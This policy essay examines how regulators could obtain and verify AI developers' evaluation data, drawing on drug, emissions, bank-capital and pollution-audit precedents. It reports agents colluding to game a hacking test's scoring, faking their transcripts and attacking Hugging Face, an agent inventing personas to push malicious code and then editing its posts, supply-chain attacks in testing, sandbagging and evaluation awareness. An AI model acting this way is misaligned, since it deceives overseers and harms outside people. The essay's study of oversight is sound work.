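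Limited time and access made METR's April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 weak evidence that the model lacked a capability, though it could still show that the model had one. METR had relatively little time and used simple agent software, so it expected that more elicitation would raise the scores. It also reported "limited access to information about the model" that it needed to interpret its results (quoted in Uuk), and it couldn't see enough of the model's reasoning to rule out sandbagging.

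Later that year, access improved somewhat. In another evaluation, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and confirmed in writing that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results. This confirmation is useful, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word for what the internal results were. With an information right, a regulator could ask for those results and compare them itself.

Even a long evaluation with good access can't fully solve the problem of evaluation awareness. In April 2026 AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

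### What the government testers found

UK AISI gives the same tests to models from different developers, which no developer can easily do with its rivals' unreleased models. Its hacking suite has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

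The top two models switched order in AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Ten attempts each are far too few to rank the models, but a regulator would learn that both could sometimes complete the attack without help. It couldn't have learned this by comparing Anthropic's own tests with OpenAI's, because the tasks and harnesses would have differed.

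AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 complicates OpenAI's earlier claim that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the scope it has been given. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour, 34 compared with 73, in a simulation of some 54,000 internal programming tasks.

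AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra's targets included simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket.

OpenAI's claim may still hold for ordinary programming, where Astra drew serious flags in about 6 of every 10,000 tasks. But an official who had read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to behave better than earlier models in AISI's simulations too. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

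Outside testers are sometimes less alarmed than the developer. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the top level for hacking in its safety framework. Its evidence included a test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI says Astra also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, also concludes that the model could threaten real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The targets differed, so Irregular's result doesn't refute OpenAI's rating. A regulator would want both assessments when deciding which systems need protection first.

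### Access that a developer can withdraw

The US government's testing body, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that CAISI can look for abilities relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026.

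Developers give CAISI this access voluntarily and can leave the arrangement whenever they like. CAISI cannot compel them to submit a model, answer a question or delay a release, so a developer that found a dangerous ability in its own tests could lawfully withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway. The Next Web can only presume that the 40 evaluations influenced policy, which suggests that outsiders know little about the results.

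UK AISI also depends on developers' agreement. A developer might cooperate because it values the free expertise or because it fears that refusing would lead to legislation. These reasons are good while relations are friendly, but they are weakest when a regulator most needs access, such as when a test could delay an expensive release or support a lawsuit.

Governments don't need permission to test models that anyone can download. AISI and CAISI jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. AISI also found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator can learn roughly what the frontier could do half a year ago by testing open models. It needs the developers' consent or a legal right of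 access to test the current frontier.

### What the records of the Hugging Face attack added

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example so far of how much an official can learn from agents' records beyond their scores. It began with a test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking task each. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", hidden data that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's makers hadn't intended. An official with only the scores would have seen agents that failed, or perhaps a few that somehow had the right flag.

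OpenAI allowed two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the records at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other.

The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents joined in. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. So they organised projects to swap the target for an easier one, tamper with the scoring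 or alter their own transcripts. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

A regulator with this account can choose a more suitable response. The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task, so the problem lay in the model's behaviour, the isolation of the agents and the faulty test. If a criminal had told them to attack it, the obvious remedy would have been stronger safeguards against misuse.

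The investigation also found that transcripts can be unreliable evidence. In about 7% of those it examined, an agent had faked part of the record, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. A digital fingerprint of the transcript wouldn't have exposed them, because the record was already false when the system saved it. Regulators may need a separate log that the agents can't access.

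### What depended on OpenAI's consent

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably want to know these things most. According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a full investigation should examine the causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

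Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice. They couldn't search its systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, and on the last visit added a much broader set of 1,196. They revised their report substantially after each return. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, they would have published a less complete account, and readers couldn't have known what was missing.

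OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praise its staff as forthcoming and stand by their findings. But they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A regulator with its own right to the records would have less reason to worry about this because it wouldn't depend on an invitation.

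### People, computers and deadlines

The 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and provided the computing free, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. One AI reader missed a large part of the data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol had also taken part in the events under investigation, and its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

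A regulator should therefore not rely on a developer's model to analyse evidence about that developer. It could buy access to a competitor's model, or run an open model on government computers. Axios reports that safeguards on American models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so it used the Chinese open model GLM 5.2.

Staff may be harder to find than computing power. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Khan points out that evaluators only have to run models, which is fairly cheap compared with training them. Rerunning the 400 hacking attempts with 100 million tokens each would take 40 billion tokens, or $200,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. That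 would pay for many such tests, but CAISI would still have to build secure systems for classified data and compete with AI companies for experts. OpenAI proposes faster hiring, but that wouldn't close the pay gap with those companies.

OpenAI's proposal would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before the release of the most capable models, once CAISI had the capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

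Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes four weeks and the deadline is six weeks. If three developers submit models on the same day, the third waits four weeks for a team, and its deadline passes when the evaluation is half done. A developer with something to hide would have a reason to submit at a busy time. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The extension would protect developers against endless delay and give the regulator its result before the release.

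*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also questions OpenAI's plan for a network of private assessors certified by CAISI. Governments usually use private assessors when there are too many cases for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner and wouldn't depend on the companies for fees. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private assessors may make sense as the number of models grows.

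### Who is independent enough?

A few organisations do much of this work. In the summer of 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and investigated OpenAI's agents. AISI has also said that it wants METR to review an incident in AISI's own testing. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, a regulator that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might have nobody to appoint.

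Some ties between assessors and developers don't involve a fee. METR takes no payment from OpenAI for such assessments, but it accepts free use of OpenAI's models and could hardly have read the transcripts without them. Uuk criticised the draft EU rules for focusing on formal contracts and leaving out computing access, research funding and seats on advisory boards. He compared them with the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for drug companies in the previous three years. He still wanted to delay the strictest exclusions, because the field is young and people who have worked for developers are often the best qualified.

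The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the necessary technical skills and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts mostly liked the proposal but asked for clarification on points including how to score financial and management independence. The Office says its position is provisional.

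The scoring system is meant for evaluators that developers bring in under the Code of Practice. The Commission could use the same criteria for its own experts under Article 92. It will probably need such experts at least until the evaluation system it plans for 2027 is ready. The Commission could also use the scores to judge how much weight to give an outside report in a developer's filing.

Testers who are independent of developers can still face pressure from their own government. In 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had left Anthropic for the job and was reportedly removed because of his connection with the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. A statute could protect testers by giving their director a fixed term and requiring them to publish results.

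### When the test does the damage

Government testing can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

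In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's volunteers to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no lasting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

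AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the network, and thought that anyone should expect the attacks under those conditions. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

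The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff didn't notice unusual traffic until the 28th. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI published its account a week later, and a second testing organisation reported similar incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI is now adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a test, and it will allow internet access only with good reason. Tighter limits may lower a model's score, because an agent that can't download a tool may fail a task that a real attacker's agent would complete. Testers can reduce this problem by copying the useful parts of the internet into the test environment, but there may not be time to do this in a four-week evaluation.

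The European Commission would have to monitor its tests especially carefully if it ordered a developer to switch off logging of them. If an agent being tested then began to attack a real company, the developer might not see it, and the Commission's own testers would have to notice and stop it.

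## How did other regulators fare when companies held the data?

Regulators of medicines, cars, banks and factories have relied on company data for decades. In several cases an outsider later measured the same thing, so we know roughly how far off the companies' figures were.

### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its clinical trials before starting them, and hand over the results when it applies for approval. The FDA therefore knows about trials that never appear in a medical journal.

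In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used the FDA's files to check what journals had published about 12 antidepressants. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of these trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published as positive, and 3 were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the published articles overstated the drugs' effect by 32% overall.

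Missing trials explain only part of this. Journals had published every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac), yet its effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the articles, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. For nefazodone, the effect was 41% smaller. Some articles had reported only certain analyses of a trial, much as an AI developer could report whichever success rate suited it.

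Turner could count the missing trials only because the companies had registered them with the FDA. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that registration revealed each trial, published or not. Without the FDA's files, researchers could have suspected that trials were missing but would have struggled to count them.

The filing duty gave the FDA the full results, but doctors and patients still saw a misleading selection. A 2007 US law was meant to fix this by requiring companies to register most trials on a public website and post the results there. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found less bias for newer antidepressants, though it had not disappeared. If filings about AI models are confidential, officials could likewise see the full results while customers see only what the developer chose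 to publish.

Drug companies file with the FDA because they can't sell a drug without its approval. The agency has less influence once it has approved the drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008 whose makers had promised to carry out 85 further studies. Five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted 8 for review. Frontier developers don't need approval to release a model in the United States or the EU, so regulators who ask them for data are in a position closer to the FDA's after approval.

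### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers need approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They test their own cars in a laboratory and send the results to the EPA, which can demand a car and repeat the test. Volkswagen's diesels passed, and the results were genuine. But software in the cars detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls down when the cars were on the road.

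In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for the next year's diesels.

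By then, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. But penalties deter only companies that expect to be caught, and Volkswagen had little reason to expect that from the laboratory test.

The EPA could have demanded every record of Volkswagen's laboratory tests without finding anything wrong. A regulator has the same problem with an AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the transcripts can be authentic and still misleading. The problem may be even harder with AI, because a model may pick up such behaviour in training without anyone at the developer knowing. Volkswagen's engineers wrote its software on purpose, so investigators could look for emails from employees who knew about it.

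Since September 2017 the EU has required new types of car to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use. This could reveal that a model is more careless or deceptive outside tests. It would reveal less about dangerous abilities, since few customers ask a model to attack a company's network.

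### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Until 2007, German banks needed about €8 of capital for every €100 in unsecured loans to a company, however risky the company was. Under Basel II, a new set of international rules, large banks could instead calculate the requirement from their own estimate of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital.

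This is the closest precedent for a capability charge, because the company takes the measurement that determines what it has to pay. Utility regulators face a related problem when they set prices using companies' own cost figures. The supervisors had strong powers on paper. A bank needed their approval before it could use a risk model for this purpose, and had to show it had already used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to check the model every year and correct it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults.

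*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how well this worked, using German central bank records from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had adopted the new method. Supervisors approved it for one group of loans at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. The banks estimated default risk for both, but the estimate changed the capital requirement only under the new rules.

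Some companies had loans from two of these banks, one under each set of rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the next year, but only one could hold less capital if its estimate was low, and that bank's estimates were 22% to 29% lower.

Actual defaults also suggest that the banks understated risk under the new rules. They estimated an average default risk of 1.8% for loans under those rules, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted. For loans under the old rules, they estimated 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The banks also charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new rules, compared with 7.9% under the old ones, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported.

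The errors were largest for the loans that looked safest. The table divides the loans under the new rules into four equal groups:

| Reported risk of default | Actual defaults compared with reported risk | Capital needed per €100 of unsecured loans, using reported risk | Using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | about 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
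| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The capital requirement rose most steeply at low estimated default rates, so a small reduction in an estimate saved the most capital there. The banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the formula had used actual default rates, with €24.4 billion of that for the quarter of loans that looked safest. Anyone designing a capability charge should therefore expect the most under-reporting where the charge rises fastest.

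Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't suddenly fall when the new rules began to apply to them, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The problem was worse for newly issued loans. One likely explanation is that staff left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. A more innocent explanation is that each bank won the most business from companies that its model happened to rate too favourably. The interest rates suggest this isn't the full explanation, but in either case the bank held too little capital. An AI developer could similarly get a low score by trying a little less hard on the tests that cost it money, without anyone recording a false number.

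The supervisors missed the pattern partly because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, with too few defaults in each to show a clear error. They also didn't see the interest rates. A regulator who receives AI test results should probably ask for some evidence that the developer produces for its own purposes, such as internal forecasts of what a model will be able to do.

American data show a similar bias. *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Banks that were short of capital reported lower risk. Across a bank's loans, the difference in the estimated chance of default could reach one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that this could raise the ratio of capital to risk on a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%. The pattern suggests that regulators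 should first check the companies with the most to gain from reporting a low number.

Regulators responded with Basel III, which sets minimum values for banks' estimates and limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total requirement. In the EU, the second rule began to apply in January 2025, and the limit is due to reach 72.5% of the standard requirement by 2030. It caps what a bank can save by under-reporting, without the supervisor having to prove that the bank did so. The European Central Bank also used about 100 staff to carry out more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models.

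Behn and colleagues doubt that more supervisors, or risk models written by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks adapt to whatever rule they face. They think simpler rules that leave banks less discretion could work better. Their data support this concern about discretion: reported risk and actual losses diverged further when banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. But no supervisor in the study had supplied its own model, so their doubt about supervisors' models remains a prediction. An experiment in India gives more reason for optimism.

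### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The Board can close a factory or cut off its electricity. Before the experiment, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The fee averaged about 24,000 rupees ($480), less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

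*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the Board changed the audit system for a random half of 473 factories. For two years, these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund at first paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, and ranged from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

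Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors reported 93% of factories within the limit, while the engineers found 41%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where they had better incentives, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

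Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters discharged less into the water. Part of this estimate comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and limiting the influence of the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The Board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little reason to clean up, even when the Board had better data.

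Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so there was no comparison group for the bonus alone. Copying only one part of the package would be risky. For example, if a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, a factory could keep looking for a lenient one.

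The Board had been involved from the start. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists this among the reasons the findings were used. In 2015 the Board began assigning auditors at random throughout the state.

The AI audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could resemble Gujarat's old system if developers choose and pay their own auditors. Random assignment would help less in AI than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified evaluators and they know the companies well. But a regulator could still pay the evaluators from a common fund and repeat one in five of their tests.

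### Reviews ordered at the firm's expense

British financial regulators can order an outside review of a company under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority decides what the review should cover. It then appoints a "skilled person", usually from an accountancy, law or consulting firm, or approves one that the company proposes. The company pays either way and must cooperate, and the regulator doesn't have to prove misconduct first. The FCA has typically ordered a few dozen reviews a year, which together cost companies tens of millions of pounds.

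In 2013 a government adviser accused the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) of pushing struggling small businesses towards collapse for its own profit. RBS hired a law firm, Clifford Chance, which found no evidence for the central allegation. The FCA used the power to order its own review from the consultancy Promontory, which examined 207 customers' cases. Promontory didn't uphold the most serious allegation either, but it found in 2016 that RBS had treated most of the viable businesses in its sample inappropriately in some way. The findings differed in large part because the two reviewers had been asked different questions.

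RBS set aside £400 million for compensation and refunds. The full report the FCA had commissioned stayed confidential until a parliamentary committee published it in 2018. Later that year the FCA concluded that it couldn't discipline the bank, because most of the lending was outside its powers.

A regulator with a similar power over AI developers could have ordered a review of the questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded, such as how its agents' behaviour arose in training. OpenAI would have had to pay for the review and couldn't have narrowed its scope. The European Commission can appoint experts too, but the AI Act's rule on recovering costs doesn't cover models as such.

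Section 166 leaves some conflicts of interest in place. A consultancy that reviews a bank may want it as a client later, and the FCA has to consider this when it appoints or approves a reviewer.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods, so if the engineers' readings were consistently higher, something was wrong with the audits. With an AI model, a higher score in the second test may only reflect a better harness or more attempts. To show that a developer misreported, a regulator has to repeat the test with the developer's own set-up, and even then the result won't show whether that set-up was good enough.

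A drug also stays the same after its trials. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Developers and their customers can change an AI model through further training or new software around it, and it isn't clear when the result should count as a new product. An incident with one version may reveal little about another. Even a delay as short as the engineers' in Gujarat could be too long for an internal model that its developer updates every day.

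Drug regulators usually know what harm to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to estimate how often it occurs. AI tests can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare these tests to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The bank study also had almost 238,000 yearly loan records under the new rules and thousands of defaults. An AI regulator would have only a handful of developers and, hopefully, too few catastrophes to check their risk estimates. It would have to rely on repeated tests, which can easily miss a bias as large as the German banks'. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10% and the developer reports 7.5%, an understatement of a quarter. If the regulator repeats the test with 400 attempts, chance alone could explain the difference.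 For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer and the regulator would each need to run about 2,000 attempts. At 100 million tokens per attempt and $5 per million tokens, the regulator's attempts would cost about $1 million for a single test.

AI models are also harder to access than cars. The West Virginia researchers needed a car and some instruments, but not Volkswagen's permission. Outsiders can't rent a model that an AI company uses only internally. AI regulators have far fewer staff than bank regulators, too. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies in 2022.

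Some of these differences could shrink. Carpenter and Ezell don't consider approval regulation impossible for AI, and suggest it may be easier in an industry with few companies, as frontier AI is now. AI models are also easier to retest than drugs or factories, because a regulator can repeat a test thousands of times without waiting for new patients or another visit. If the law required developers to keep an exact copy of every model version they had tested, a regulator could retest those versions years later with a better harness and find what the first test had missed.

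## Could a regulator set a price on capability with this data?

A regulator that can obtain and check a developer's test results could also use them to set a capability charge, which would make the developer pay for the harm its model will probably cause to other people. Economists call such a tax Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about factories whose smoke harmed the neighbours at no cost to the owner. If the tax equals the harm, the owner runs the factory only when its benefits outweigh its total costs, including the harm to the neighbours.

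### What the regulator would have to know

The right amount depends on what the model can do, how much harm that ability causes in the world, and how well the safeguards prevent misuse. For a model that can hack, a simple version of the calculation is:

*expected harm = attempted attacks × share that get past the safeguards × success rate × damage per success*

Suppose criminals try to use a model for 10,000 attacks a year. The safeguards stop 95% of these attempts, 10% of the remaining 500 succeed, and each success costs its victims $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the safeguards stopped only 90%, it would be $200 million. If they still stopped 95% but 65% of the remaining attempts succeeded, it would be $650 million.

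Evaluation data can help officials estimate the success rate and the effect of safeguards, but not how many criminals will try or how much a break-in costs a hospital. Officials would need police records, insurance claims and a lot of guesswork to estimate those. If the average damage were $10 million instead of $2 million, the charge should be five times as high, however good the test data were.

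Catastrophic risks are even harder to price because there are no past cases to count. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, call the capability, probability and expected harm behind such risks "inherently speculative". A regulator could still set a charge, but the amount would depend mostly on its own judgement of how bad a disaster might be.

### Has anyone proposed such a charge?

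No jurisdiction appears to have a capability charge, and no bill in Congress appears to propose one. Current proposals would tax a company's size, its shares or its data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

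Data centres became a target for new taxes around the midterm elections of November 2026. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee from 2027, has released a draft tax on the gross receipts of data-centre services (Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026)). The draft does not set a rate. Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested 10%, and Senator Bernie Moreno wants a tax equal to the incentives a data centre receives from state and local governments, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren would make larger data centres pay more (Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). President Trump has threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, without giving details (AP's *US tech companies that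 build AI data centers in other countries*).

None of these is law. Virginia's legislature has gone further and approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But the tax would cost a developer the same for a model that can hack into a bank as for one that can only translate menus, if both used the same amount of electricity.

### Why a tax can fail when developers are optimistic

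Even with good test results, a charge may not lead a developer to make the right decisions. The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is at least as optimistic about the risks as the regulator. In the first of two periods, the developer releases its product to everyone or to a limited number of test users. In the second, everyone learns what the test revealed, and the developer either expands the release or withdraws the product.

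The simplest tax makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. Suppose a model would earn $400 million, the regulator expects it to cause $500 million of harm, and the developer expects only $100 million. The developer expects a profit of $300 million after tax, so it releases the model, although the regulator expects society to lose $100 million. This tax would work if both expected the same harm and the developer could pay for all the damage. But a company with $400 million can't pay for $10 billion of harm, so it has little reason to worry about the other $9.6 billion.

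The regulator could instead charge $500 million in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop the release in this example but wouldn't lead to the right amount of testing. Suppose a successful test would open a market worth $1 billion. A developer that is 90% sure of success values the test at $900 million, while one that is 20% sure values it at $200 million. If both pay the same tax per test user, the confident developer will expose far more people to an unproven model.

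To correct this, the regulator would have to tax the confident developer more. But it can't observe what developers believe, and if it asked, both would claim to have doubts in order to pay the lower rate. With one rate for everybody, some developers would test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of test users instead. If the risk is clearly small, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of test users and uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. The maximum is lower when a small group is enough to reveal the harm, and higher when the information is worth more compared with the harm during the test. The regulator doesn't need to know the developers' beliefs, because every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the regulator would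 allow and so tests up to the limit.

Testing by partial release makes no sense if the release can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. The regulator then has to allow or forbid the release based on what it already knows.

A framework proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, which is not yet a bill, includes something like the second stage. Developers would have to demonstrate in government testing facilities that high-risk systems are safe, and get federal approval before releasing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

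The argument of Guerreiro and colleagues depends on the strong assumption that the regulator sees the test results as clearly as the developer does. They say they aren't trying to solve the problem of extracting hidden information. In practice, a developer that distorts its results could mislead a regulator deciding on a release, just as it could mislead one calculating a tax. The two-stage rule therefore works best if the regulator runs or repeats the tests itself.

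Their model also assumes that harm grows with the number of customers, so an AI model that a company used only internally would count as harmless. They measure success by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator that was too fearful would block useful AI models and still count as right. They accept that taxes work well when developers know more about the risks than the regulator does and the two broadly agree about them.

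A tax at a single fixed rate per user fails, but a tax can be designed to have the same effect as a limit. The preprint's appendix describes one that confiscates a developer's revenue if the developer departs from the approved number of users.

### What makes something taxable

According to Faivre and Cen, a tax should fall on something that officials can verify from records, that is close to the harm, and that the company can reduce. Capability is fairly close to the harm, and a company can reduce it by training a weaker model. But the company can also reduce *measured* capability by testing less thoroughly, which is much cheaper and leaves the danger unchanged.

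Faivre and Cen see a similar problem in tax discounts for models that do well on safety benchmarks, because companies may learn to pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk. They recommend updating the benchmarks and watching for gaming, so the tax authority would need experts in AI testing as well as accountants. This weakens one of their better arguments for taxing AI, that governments already have auditors and collection systems. Few of those auditors could tell from a transcript whether a model was performing below its ability.

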